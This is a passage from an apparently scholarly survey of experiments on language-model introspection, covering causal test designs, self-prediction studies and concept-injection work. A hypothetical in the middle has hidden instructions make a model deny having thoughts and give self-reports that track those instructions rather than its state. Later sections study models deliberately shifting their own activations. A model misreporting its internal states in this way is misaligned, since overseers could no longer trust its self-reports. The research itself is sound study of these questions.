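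This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the speaker must be able to check. Whether it helps the diarist is less clear, because rats are public, and a guard at the door could have compared the prisoner's marks with them. So the example doesn't show that someone can follow a rule when nobody could check it even in principle. Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, thinks that the diary argument fails anyway, and that languages that are private only by accident add to its problems. The argument would prove too much if it implied that the last speaker of a dying language couldn't mean anything.

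Researchers can test language models without settling this dispute. Wittgenstein himself describes a case that an outsider can check. Whenever the diarist writes "S", a manometer shows that her blood pressure has risen, and she learns to report the rise from her sensation alone. Her sign now has a use that others can understand, and they can count how often she is right. The encyclopedia adds that it no longer matters whether her sensation was "really" the same each time in some further, private sense. Her route to her blood pressure is still private, though, because she doesn't look at the manometer.

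The beetle and diary examples count only against in-principle privacy. They don't rule out private routes, since the woman with the manometer has one. They also allow privileged access, because she may be better than her doctor at noticing a rise in her blood pressure when neither has an instrument. A merely unexpressed state, like Pam's belief about her officemate's name, isn't hidden in principle, so the examples don't count against it either. In-principle privacy can't be tested, because an instrument that detected the state would show that it wasn't private in this sense, and without such an instrument no one could compare the state with the report.

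A researcher can inspect a language model's internal states, unlike the beetle in Wittgenstein's thought experiment, which only the owner of the box can see. She can also insert a state of her choice and see whether the model's description changes. If it does, the state affects the report. The model also learned the words it uses from other people's writing, so its report isn't in a private language.

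### Change the state and keep the text

An outsider can check whether a language model's self-report took a private route by changing the model's internal state while keeping the visible text the same. If the report changes, it took a private route. The same reasoning applies to employment discrimination, where an employee's sex might affect a decision directly or through her qualifications. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, quotes a ruling that the central question is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race, sex or age and everything else had been the same. The model's internal state corresponds to the employee's sex, the visible text to her qualifications, and the self-report to the employer's decision.

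Statisticians call this the *controlled direct effect*. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces it to work by Robins in 1986 on treatments that patients receive one after another. In the notation of *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), adapted to self-reports, it is

CDE(t) = E[R(1, t) − R(0, t)]

Here R(1, t) is the report the model would give if researchers produced the state and set the text to t, and R(0, t) is the report it would give with the same text but without the state. R is 1 if the model reports the state and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over many runs. If the model reports the state in 60% of runs with it and 10% of runs without it, the effect is 0.5. Because the experimenter sets the text as well as the state, she doesn't have to wait for the model to write the same words twice.

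An outsider could toss a coin before each run to decide whether to plant the concept of the sea in the model's activations. In both conditions, she has the software insert the same prepared reply in place of whatever the model would have written, then asks the model whether it notices an unusual thought. She records the probability of "yes" before the software samples an answer and compares it between the two conditions.

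*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changes a model's activations while leaving the visible text alone, then asks the model whether a disturbance occurred and where. Moving the disturbance to a different place in the text is a useful further check, because the model's answer should change to match the new location. Lindsey instead lets the model write freely and relies on his rule that the model must detect the concept before mentioning it.

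The result can depend on which text the researcher holds fixed. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when he is receiving a certain treatment, which helps him only if he has taken aspirin. If his doctors hold his aspirin at the untreated level of zero, the treatment does nothing, but if they always give him aspirin, it works. A model might likewise be able to detect a planted concept only after writing "Let me check what I am thinking", and might write this only when the concept is present. A researcher who held the text fixed without that sentence would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that there was no private route. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) notes that the controlled effect can vary with the value held fixed even when the treatment does not affect that variable. So one positive result shows that a private route exists, but a negative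 result rules it out only for the texts tried.

Pearl also defines a *natural direct effect*, which is the effect of a change when the text stays as it would have been without that change. This is usually hard to measure in medicine, because doctors would have to test the same patients both with and without the treatment, but researchers can rerun a language model from exactly the same starting point. They can let the unaltered model write its reply, then plant the concept and make the model reread that reply.

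They can also measure the route through the text by planting the concept, saving what the model writes, then giving those words to the unaltered model and asking for a self-report. They must also recompute the cached activations, which would otherwise preserve the concept. If the unaltered model now reports thinking about the sea, it must have got this from the words. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), a later paper that reuses Pearl's title, calls the corresponding quantity the *natural indirect effect*. A model can use both routes, so finding an effect through the text doesn't rule out the private one.

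A successful test has limits. Lindsey concedes that planting concepts puts a model in an unnatural situation, so the test shows that a private route can work, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary conversation. The intervention may also change something besides the intended state, and the report may depend on that other change. This is one form of *causal bypassing*, which *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* tries to prevent through training. The model that was merely pushed into saying "love" would also pass, since the test doesn't require a metacognitive representation.

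### Why finding cases with the same text is not enough

Existing conversations with the same text are a poor test of whether a model's reports match its states, although they would be easier to use. A transformer that processes the same complete text twice normally has the same activations both times, so there is no difference in state for the reports to match. If the states do differ, something outside the text caused the difference, such as an instruction that the researcher can't see, and it may have affected the reports as well.

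Suppose a researcher can see users' conversations with a model, but not the company's hidden instructions. When present, these instructions tell the model to be cheerful and to deny having any thoughts of its own. Without them, the model always claims to notice a happy thought, whether or not it has one. It opens with the same cheerful greeting if a happy concept is active inside it, if the instructions are present, or both. The concept and the instructions are each present half the time, independently of each other. The researcher collects 300 conversations that open with the greeting.

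| Cause of the greeting | Conversations | Model claims a happy thought |
|---|---|---|
| Concept only | 100 | 100 |
| Concept and instructions | 100 | 0 |
| Instructions only | 100 | 0 |

The model's claims to notice a happy thought depend entirely on its instructions, even though they seem to show self-knowledge. The model makes this claim in half of the 200 conversations where it has such a thought and in none of the 100 where it doesn't. The researcher created this correlation by looking only at cheerful greetings. If the happy thought didn't cause the greeting, the instructions must have. *Bayesian identification of structural coefficients in causal models* describes the same effect with a blood pressure drug and exercise. Among people with equally healthy readings, those who don't take the drug are more likely to exercise.

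The illusion disappears if the researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to plant the concept and has the software write the greeting every time. The instructions are then equally common with and without the concept, so the model claims to have a happy thought half the time either way.

She could also have avoided the mistake by obtaining the instructions and comparing only conversations in which they were the same, but she would have had to know that they mattered. *BayesGmed*, a software package for analysing direct and indirect effects, lists the assumptions needed to estimate these effects without an experiment. These include that there is no unmeasured common cause of the treatment and the outcome, or of the intermediate variable and the outcome. Pearl's controlled effect needs no such assumption if researchers randomise both the state and the text.

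### How much a report can reveal

In another hypothetical example, researchers put a model into state A or state B with equal probability and keep the text identical in both cases. The model then reports which state it is in. It is right 70% of the time, with the same error rate for each state.

The model says "A" in 70% of the runs in state A and 30% of the runs in state B, so the controlled direct effect is 0.4. To see how much someone learns from the report, we can measure information in *bits*, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Before the report, a listener is uncertain by exactly one bit. Afterwards, she is 70% sure of one answer, and her remaining uncertainty is

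H = −0.7 × log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

The report therefore carries about 0.12 bits of information about the state, while the text carries none, so any observer who has only the text will be right half the time. This is a big advantage over comparing the model with a particular observer, because the researcher doesn't have to worry that a better observer would have matched the model's accuracy.

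An eighth of a bit is enough to distinguish the model from one that is only guessing over 100 answers. A guessing model would get at least 70 right about once in 25,000 attempts. The listener can also take the majority answer from 25 independent runs in the same state, which will be right about 98% of the time.

The percentage of correct answers can be misleading if a model makes one kind of error more than the other. Suppose a model says "yes" in 20% of the runs in which researchers plant a concept and never in the other runs. If they plant a concept in half of the runs, the model is right 60% of the time. Its answers still carry about 0.11 bits, almost as much as in the first example, where the model was right 70% of the time, because a "yes" always means that a concept was planted. A model that says "yes" every time is right in half of the runs, but its answers carry no information about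 which runs those are.

### A private route without an advantage

A self-report that takes a private route may be less accurate than a reading of the text. Suppose researchers make a model gloomy in half of its runs and have it write a short story in each run. A careful reader can identify the gloomy runs from the stories 90 times in 100. The model reports directly from its activations, without using the story, and is right only 70 times in 100.

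If the researchers give the model the same neutral story in every run, its reports stay 70% accurate, while the reader's accuracy drops to 50%. If they swap the stories without changing the model's state, the model's reports stay the same, while the reader's answers change with the stories. So the model has a private route to its gloom, but under normal conditions the reader is more accurate. On Lindsey's view, this report meets the internality criterion. It fails the comparative definition if the reader uses no more computation than the model does.

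Even if observers do as well as a model, the model may still have a private route. To find out, an experimenter has to change the model's state while holding the text fixed.

### Ruling out other explanations

Holding the earlier output fixed rules out only one rival explanation, because a model could also guess its state from the prompt. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models read short descriptions of people's actions and predicted labels derived from their own activations. A probe trained to recognise unethical actions had produced these labels, so a model could do well just by judging the actions. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the ethical labels used to train the probe and trained a new one. The new probe still measured something in the activations, but not something a reader would recognise as a moral judgment.

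This makes guessing from the prompt much harder but not impossible, because the prompt determines the activations of an unaltered model. Researchers can break that connection completely only by setting the state themselves, at random. If they choose a new random state for each run, the model also can't work out the state from facts about itself that it learned in training, because the state was chosen after training ended.

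Even then, a model might detect only that something unusual is happening. It could correctly answer "yes" when researchers plant the concept of the sea, without identifying the concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* compares meaningful changes with random disturbances of matching impact, and includes sham runs in which nothing changes. Singh and colleagues add a condition in which the prompt alone pushes the model towards a concept. If the model can't tell this from a change to its activations, its "yes" may be a response to anything unusual.

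A planted concept might also make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey checks for this by planting the same concepts and asking unrelated questions that the model would normally answer with "no".

| Rival explanation | What the model may be doing | Design that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from output | Working out its state from what it has already written | Insert the same earlier output in every condition |
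| Inference from input | Guessing its state from the prompt | Use the same prompt and choose the state at random |
| Stored knowledge | Repeating something it learned about itself in training | Set a new random state for each run after training has ended |
| General anomaly | Noticing that something is odd, but not what | Make the model tell the planted state apart from odd prompts and from random disturbances of matching impact |
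| Bias towards "yes" | Agreeing more readily because of the intervention | Plant the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose usual answer is "no" |

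## Whether models know themselves better than observers of the same text

Under the comparative definition, a model introspects only if it finds out about itself more reliably than an outsider can. Researchers usually test this by using a second language model as the outsider. Since 2024, these comparisons have given conflicting results, which depend a lot on what the two models have to predict and how alike they are.

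### Two models predict the same behaviour

The best-known comparison is in *Looking Inward* (2024), in which Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model given the words "Near the summits of Mount" might continue with "Fuji". The researchers asked what the second character of the model's answer would be if it received that prompt, so the correct reply was "u". They did not ask for the word itself because a model can produce it by ignoring the question and continuing the prompt. They also asked whether an answer would be an even number, or whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave them the original prompts in separate conversations to see what they actually did.

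Before any special training, the models did about as well at predicting their own behaviour as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on sets of prompts it had not seen. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

This improvement doesn't show that GPT-4o consulted anything inside itself, because the examples contained a lot of information about how it behaves. So the researchers gave a second model the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour, and had it predict what the first model would do.

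| Model making the prediction | Accuracy on Llama 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o predicted itself better than Llama could, and vice versa, so the difference can't be because one of them was better at the task in general. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

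Two further results are hard to explain by what the models learned from their training examples. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should expect the second letter of its answer to be "a" 70% of the time. The training examples showed only the model's most likely answers, not these percentages. Yet training Llama on its own behaviour cut the average error in its estimates of such percentages from 23.0 to 8.7, whereas training it to predict another model cut the error only to 21.3. In the other experiment, the trained GPT-4o was trained further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself, to change its behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

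The models failed when the answer they had to predict was long. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer, which matters more in practice. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

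### Trying out the answer

Binder and colleagues suggest that their models succeeded by self-simulation. The question about Mount Fuji contains the original prompt, so the model can work out the next word as it normally would. "Fuji" would form in some middle layer, and later layers would pick out its second letter. This would explain why the models' predictions reflected how likely their different answers were, since the possible words would be represented inside them with different strengths. It would also explain why GPT-4o's predictions changed when its behaviour did, since the simulation would run on the changed model.

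Simulation also explains the failures. Each word of a film review depends on the words the model has already sampled, so the model would have to work through a long sequence of steps before giving its one-word reply. It doesn't have enough layers to do this without writing the review out.

A person who is asked which animal she would name if asked for one can also silently name one and report it. This route is private, but she may not have been thinking of any animal before she heard the question. A model that simulates its answer may likewise be reporting a state that the question produced, as Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done when asked about the length of a line. Predicting its answer this way is therefore weak evidence that a model can report what was already going on inside it.

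### How similarity can look like self-knowledge

A model can also describe itself more accurately than an outsider can merely because the outsider is different. A cook who learned everything she knows from one book can tell you how much salt she puts in soup by remembering what the book recommends. She will usually be right about herself and about anyone else who learned from that book, but less often about cooks who used another. Her answer matches her cooking because both come from the book, so she doesn't need to consult her own habits.

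Each model may have done better on itself because Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), who later proposed the comparative definition with a fourth researcher, tried to rule this out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 openly available models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Some pairs of models differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. A model with real access to its own knowledge should describe itself better than it describes even a model this similar.

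In the first experiment, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect that makes one grammatical and the other not. They measured a model's knowledge directly by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked the model about the sentences, for example which was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other (ΔMeta). For every pair of models A and B, they compared how closely A's ΔMeta followed B's ΔDirect across the sentences with how closely it followed A's own ΔDirect.

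The models usually judged grammar correctly by either measure, but the two measures agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. To look for introspection, Song and colleagues focused on 294 pairs of sentences on which at least some models disagreed. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of nearly identical or closely related models. Only the probabilities of unrelated models were a significantly worse match. A second experiment, on which of two words was more likely to come next, also found no sign of introspection.

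This makes Binder's main comparison much less convincing, because an advantage over a model from another company would be expected even without introspection. It doesn't refute the whole study, since Song and colleagues gave their models no training in self-description, and Binder's models also did badly without it. The experiment in which GPT-4o changed its behaviour is also harder to explain by similarity, because its predictions fitted its current version better than its previous one, even though the two were very similar.

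Song and colleagues' test may also have been unusually hard because of the state it asked about. Later tokens cannot attend to the top layer's output, so a model asked about a sentence it has just read may have no direct access to the probabilities it gave that sentence, even if it has access to other states.

### Training models to describe their own activations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked models about their internal workings instead of their behaviour. They used directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, each of which responds to some kind of text. For example, an automated tool might describe a direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" as "city names". The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B itself and several other models to produce these descriptions when a direction was inserted into their input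 as if it were a token. Models whose activation vectors differed in length from Llama-3.1-8B's also learned to convert between the two lengths.

The first score below measures agreement with the reference descriptions of new directions. The second is for activations from ordinary text and measures how well the description predicts where the activation pattern appears. Both have a maximum of 100.

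| Model giving the description | New directions | Activations from ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the model described) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation prepared beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation learned from scratch | 63.9 | 12.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B clearly beat Qwen3-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, but its close relatives did about as well. The 70B model also improved greatly when Li and colleagues first trained it to align its activations with Llama-3.1-8B's. They conclude that the similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one can explain the other. They call a model's advantage in explaining itself privileged access, but this advantage fits the objection from Singh and colleagues that such a model merely doesn't have to learn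 to translate another model's activations.

Another reason not to treat the descriptions as introspection is that the researchers gave the model the activations to describe. Even if the model interpreted them unusually well, it didn't have to find out for itself what state it was in.

The self-advantage extended to two other tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B predicted what would happen to its answer if researchers replaced some of its activations, such as those for "Paris", with activations from a sentence about Rome. Its predictions were exactly right in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the other, Qwen predicted whether a hint such as "Hint: A" would change its answer to a multiple-choice question. It was exactly right in 83.4% of cases, compared with 58.1% for Llama. Without training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions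 so that the hint changed its answer in about half.

The hint task is the most relevant to self-knowledge because the model saw only text. Its answer was a single letter, so it could have simulated its choice with and without the hint. Binder's models had no advantage on a similar task, perhaps because some of its questions were about how they would react to a follow-up message.

### Contests since then

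*Introspective Coupling* (2026) used similar hint questions and found that models' explanations can track changes in the models' behaviour. The training examples all described the original model, but training slightly changed how the model behaved. Its explanations ended up fitting the new behaviour better than the original behaviour it had been trained to describe. The same thing happened in four more models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. As in Binder's experiment with the altered GPT-4o, the two models being compared were very closely related, so similarity is less likely to account for the better fit than in comparisons between different companies' models.

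The advantage tends to disappear with less artificial questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how they would behave if something in a conversation were different. Training helped both models a great deal, but each learned to judge claims about the other as well as the other did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also compared Llama with Qwen and found no consistent advantage for a model explaining itself. The explaining model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself.

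Models don't seem to have an advantage in predicting whether their own answers are correct, either. In some of the tests in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct, and in others it was about as good. This is not very surprising, because correctness depends on the world as well as on the model, so simulating its own answer isn't enough for a model to predict whether the answer is true.

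*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) comes close to testing Ryle's suggestion that people know themselves better only because they have seen more of their own behaviour. Models predicted how often they would behave in various ways. The correlation between their predictions and the actual rates was 0.04 when they had only an abstract description of the behaviour, and 0.19 when they also had a record of their past behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. The models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's.

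*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judged explanations of a model's behavior by whether they helped a separate model predict what the first would do. In every family tested, a model's own explanations helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may have come from written reasoning that the other models had not seen. But Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning, also had an advantage. The other models' explanations came from different families, however, so the comparison didn't control for similarity between models as Song and colleagues did.

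The evidence that models know themselves better than observers do is strongest when a model could simulate a short answer, and it weakens as the behaviour becomes longer or more open-ended. This suggests that models have this advantage mostly because they can try out an answer before giving it.

### Reporting labels made from hidden activations

Comparing how well a model and an observer predict the model's behaviour is an indirect test of access to internal states, because the observer can also see that behaviour. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) instead had models predict labels calculated from their own activations. They adapted *neurofeedback*, in which people see a measurement of their own brain activity and try to change it.

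The researchers gave a model sentences in which someone describes a moral or immoral action. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations at one layer to get a list of numbers a. They then chose a direction w and calculated

score = w · a

which is the same multiply-and-add step that a probe performs. Sentences with high scores got one label and sentences with low scores the other. The model saw many labelled sentences, without being told what the labels meant, and had to label a new one.

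One direction was the one that best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others came from *principal component analysis*, a standard method for finding the directions in which activations vary most. Llama-3.1-8B improved as it saw more examples. It did best with the moral direction and, among the others, generally did better with those that accounted for more of the variation. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their activations.

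A reader without access to the activations might do as well as the model by judging the actions. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the moral labels to produce a direction with no meaning that a reader would recognise. With these labels, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label. The 70-billion-parameter version and a Qwen model had similar results.

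For the directions from principal component analysis, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the unprocessed input alone, as they had for false evidence about capital cities. The classifiers matched or beat the model's own predictions, this time with the same number of training examples as the model.

The classifiers show that the task can be done without access to the model's activations. They don't by themselves show how the model did it, since it could have reached the same answers by a different method. The shuffled labels are better evidence of how the model did it, because it did badly just when the sentences no longer gave it useful clues.

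Ji-An and colleagues could reply that the shuffled labels picked out an obscure direction, along which the activations may hardly vary. They had already found that models report such directions poorly. Perhaps models have access only to the prominent and meaningful parts of their states, just as people can report a headache but not the activity of a particular neuron. But the meaningful parts are also the easiest for a reader to guess from the text, so this experiment can't distinguish a model with access only to its meaningful states from one that has access to none of its states and infers them from the text.

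### Changing a state while the words stay the same

Researchers can also keep a model's written text the same and test whether the model can still change its activations. Lindsey told Claude models to write a particular sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. He measured how closely the activations on the sentence's words matched a pattern for aquariums. The match was stronger when he told the model to think about aquariums than when he told it not to, but it was above the usual level in both cases. Offering a reward for thinking about aquariums had a similar effect. All the models he tested showed the basic result, whatever their general ability.

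*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) repeated this test with a model that processes images as well as text. The model always wrote the same sentence about what a photograph showed, while the instructions told it either to imagine some other thing or not to think about that thing. Both instructions named the thing, so merely reading its name can't explain a difference between them. Across the later layers examined, 95–99% of concepts had a stronger pattern when the model was told to imagine them. For an unrelated concept, the figure was 35–59%, with no consistent advantage for either instruction, so the instructions seem to have affected the named concept specifically.

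A model doesn't need to know its own state to produce these results. If you tell someone to picture an aquarium, she can do it without checking whether she has succeeded. And anyone who reads the instruction knows what she is supposed to picture.

Ji-An and colleagues also tested whether a model can control its activations when it cannot choose its words. They showed the model labelled sentences and told it to imitate one label, but chose its next sentence at random. The model still shifted its activations towards the requested label, though much less than when it wrote its own sentence. Aoki and colleagues object that the examples reveal what the label means. After reading several kind sentences, the model may plan to write another, and its activations may reflect this plan even though the researchers replaced its words.

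In their own experiment, from September 2026, the researchers told four models (two versions of Llama and two of Qwen, with between 8 and 70 billion parameters) to maximise a score while repeating one fixed sentence, but not what they had to control to do so. A probe used the activations to estimate the probability p that the sentence was, for example, positive in tone. The model then saw only a number. In one condition the number was 100p, rounded down, so positive activations earned a high score. In the second it was 100 minus that figure, which rewarded negative activations, and in the third it was random. This continued for 50 turns. The researchers tested three properties (positive tone, moral acceptability and truth), with about 250 sentences for each.

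For tone, the middle-layer activations became more positive in all three conditions, even with random scores, so repeating the sentence seems to be enough to change a model's state. The important comparison is therefore between the conditions that rewarded opposite states, which Aoki and colleagues made at the final turn in 120 settings, covering different models, layers and properties. Half of these settings used the probe's reading and half used the model's own judgement of the sentence.

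In 45 of the 120 settings, the difference was statistically significant and in the right direction. That is far more than chance would produce, but the results varied by model. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45, and the larger Qwen3-32B for only 6. The differences were also small, always less than half a standard deviation. Even at half a standard deviation, a randomly chosen session that rewarded positive activations would score higher than one that rewarded negative activations only about 64% of the time.

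The positive results may not reflect control. The fixed sentence was the same in each condition, but the model could also read its scores, which differed. If a model's activations become more positive regardless of the condition, its scores will rise when the researchers reward positive activations and fall when they reward negative ones. If the good news of rising scores then makes the activations still more positive than the bad news of falling scores does, the activations in the two conditions will diverge without the model controlling them. Of the 45 significant results, 24 concerned tone, as one would expect if this happened. Researchers could test this explanation by showing a model the scores from an earlier session instead of its own and checking whether its activations move in the same way.

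Lindsey's results are compatible with those of Aoki and colleagues because the two experiments set different tasks. In Lindsey's experiment, the instruction specified which concept to activate, and the model only had to keep it active while writing about something else. In Aoki and colleagues' experiment, the model had to find which of many possible changes to its activations would raise the score. This requires a model to vary its internal state from one turn to the next without varying its words, keep track of what it did, and identify which changes raised the score. A model could fail at any of these steps and still be able to activate the concept of an aquarium when instructed.

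Other differences between the experiments may matter. The newer one relied on probes that were right only about 73% of the time, so the score was noisy. Lindsey's use of Claude models is unlikely to be the main reason for the different results, since even the weaker ones followed his instruction. The short training period may be more important. Ji-An and colleagues point out that people and animals usually practise neurofeedback for hours or days, long enough for connections in the brain to change, whereas these models had 50 turns and their weights stayed the same.

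## Whether models notice a planted concept before they mention it

In tests of control, researchers ask a model to change its own state. With *concept injection*, they change the state themselves and then ask the model whether it noticed anything. Because they chose the change, they know which report would be correct.

### How researchers plant a concept

Researchers first need a pattern of activations that stands for the concept. To find one for bread, Lindsey gave a Claude model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at the last token before its reply. Those activations also reflect things that have nothing to do with bread, such as the fact that a user has just asked for information. He therefore subtracted the average activations for 100 other words in the same request. The result is a *concept vector*:

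v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

He then added a multiple of this vector to the activations in one layer while the model processed a different prompt:

h → h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers for a token at that layer, and α is a strength that Lindsey set to 1, 2, 4 or 8. The injection does not change the text of the prompt.

In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that he could plant "thoughts" in its mind and would plant one about a specific word in half of the trials. He then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" He started adding the vector just before this question and continued until the end of the reply, so the vector was still affecting the model while it wrote.

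### One success in five

Lindsey used 50 concepts, including dust, denim and secrecy. Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model he tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials when the concept was planted at the best strength and in the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to notice a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Another Claude model graded the replies. In 100 trials with nothing planted, Opus 4.1 never claimed to notice a thought. The model had no list of words to choose from, so it could hardly have named the right concept so often by luck.

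These figures are imprecise. Each setting had 50 trials, and 10 successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 33%. No false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Lindsey also picked the best setting after trying many, which inflates the measured success rate. This effect may be small, though. *Did I See It or Think It?* chose its settings for another model using 50 concepts, on which the model succeeded 38% of the time, and then found a success rate of 33% on 100 new concepts.

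Opus 4.1 failed most trials, usually by denying that it noticed anything. When Lindsey planted "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Concepts planted at high strength dominated its answers. For example, it claimed to see a speck of dust instead of reporting a thought about dust. It did best with abstract nouns, such as "justice" and "betrayal".

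Lindsey tested whether the injections biased the model towards "yes" by asking it 20 unrelated questions whose right answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections did not make it say yes more often.

This control is weaker than it seems, because a model may be much surer about breathing underwater than about what is going on inside it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ran a similar control on an open model, but looked separately at four of Lindsey's questions that the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In their most comparable set of prompts, planting a concept changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on those four. So planting a concept can push a model towards "yes" when it is uncertain while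 barely affecting its firm answers.

The model might also claim to detect a thought because this lets it talk about the planted concept, such as bread. Lindsey therefore tried a version in which the model could describe any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested two open models, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, rewarding detection but penalising any mention of a concept. The models still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms, so a tendency to mention the concept can't fully explain the results.

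### Why the order of the words matters

The rule that a model must claim to detect a thought before it mentions the concept excludes some correct answers. In one trial, Lindsey planted "amphitheaters" in a late layer. Opus 4.1 first denied detecting a thought, then wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters — wait, that's odd". It then said that it did detect a thought, about amphitheaters.

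The model's second answer was correct, but any reader could have inferred it from the out-of-place word. In a successful trial, the model claims to notice a planted thought before it has written anything that reveals one, so the claim must depend on its activations.

Timing supports a model's first claim to have noticed something more strongly than it supports what the model says later. When Lindsey planted "poetry", the model said that it detected something like "a whisper" and wrote about language before it suggested poetry. A concept can influence a model's choice of words before its name appears, and the model can read those words as it continues. A model that recognises a concept late may still have done so from its internal states rather than its own text, but the transcript can't show which.

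A stricter version of the timing test scores only the first token of the answer, before the model has written anything it could use as evidence. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, the prompt contained ten labelled tokens. The researchers added a concept vector at one of them or at none, and the model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". Gemma-3-12B chose the right label in 66% of the altered trials, Qwen3-4B in 54% and LLaMA-3.1-8B in 44%. Guessing among the ten labels would have been right 10% of the time.

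These rates are for favourable cases, because the study kept only the 300 concepts each model had located best in earlier trials. The LLaMA model also gave many false alarms. When nothing had changed, it answered "none" only 63% of the time on average, and only 13% of the time when the labels were digits in a shuffled order. The models also didn't have to identify the concept.

### Detecting a concept and naming it

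Lindsey considers detecting the thought more interesting than naming it. Once a model says it detects a thought, it isn't surprising that it names the right one, because the vector pushes it towards that word, as in the "love" case.

Researchers can test naming separately from detection by starting the model's reply with a sentence that says it detects a thought, so that the model only has to name the concept. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) did this with Mamba-3 and Nemotron, two models that carry information forward in a running internal state. Mamba-3 ranked the right word first for 49 of 101 concepts, and Nemotron for 93 of 99. One of these words, "lightning", ranked below 18,000th in both models when nothing had been planted. The planted state clearly caused the answers, but the models did not have to decide whether there was anything to detect.

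Models can also detect an injection without identifying it. In one setting of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of the concepts but detected and named only 4.6%. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors in 9 of 100 trials when they were strong enough, though the words it gave for them followed no clear pattern. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* argues that models generally detect injections without reliable access to their content.

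An impulse to say the word doesn't fully explain why models name a planted concept, however. *Did I See It or Think It?* planted the same concepts in Gemma-3-27B under two prompts. The model gave the exact concept word in 31.3% of trials when the prompt asked about injected thoughts, but in only 3.3% when it asked for the first word that came to mind. If the impulse alone were responsible, the second prompt should have worked at least as well as the first. Perhaps many ordinary words compete with the planted one when a model can say anything, and fewer do when the question is about an injected thought. Even so, the model's answer depended on the prompt as well as the impulse.

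### Planted thoughts and text on the page

Lindsey made his concept vectors from a model's activations as it read text, so planting one might make the model behave as if it had read the word "bread" in the prompt. To test this, he showed the model a sentence and planted an unrelated concept on the sentence's tokens. In one version he asked the model what word it thought about when it read the sentence, and in the other he asked it to repeat the sentence.

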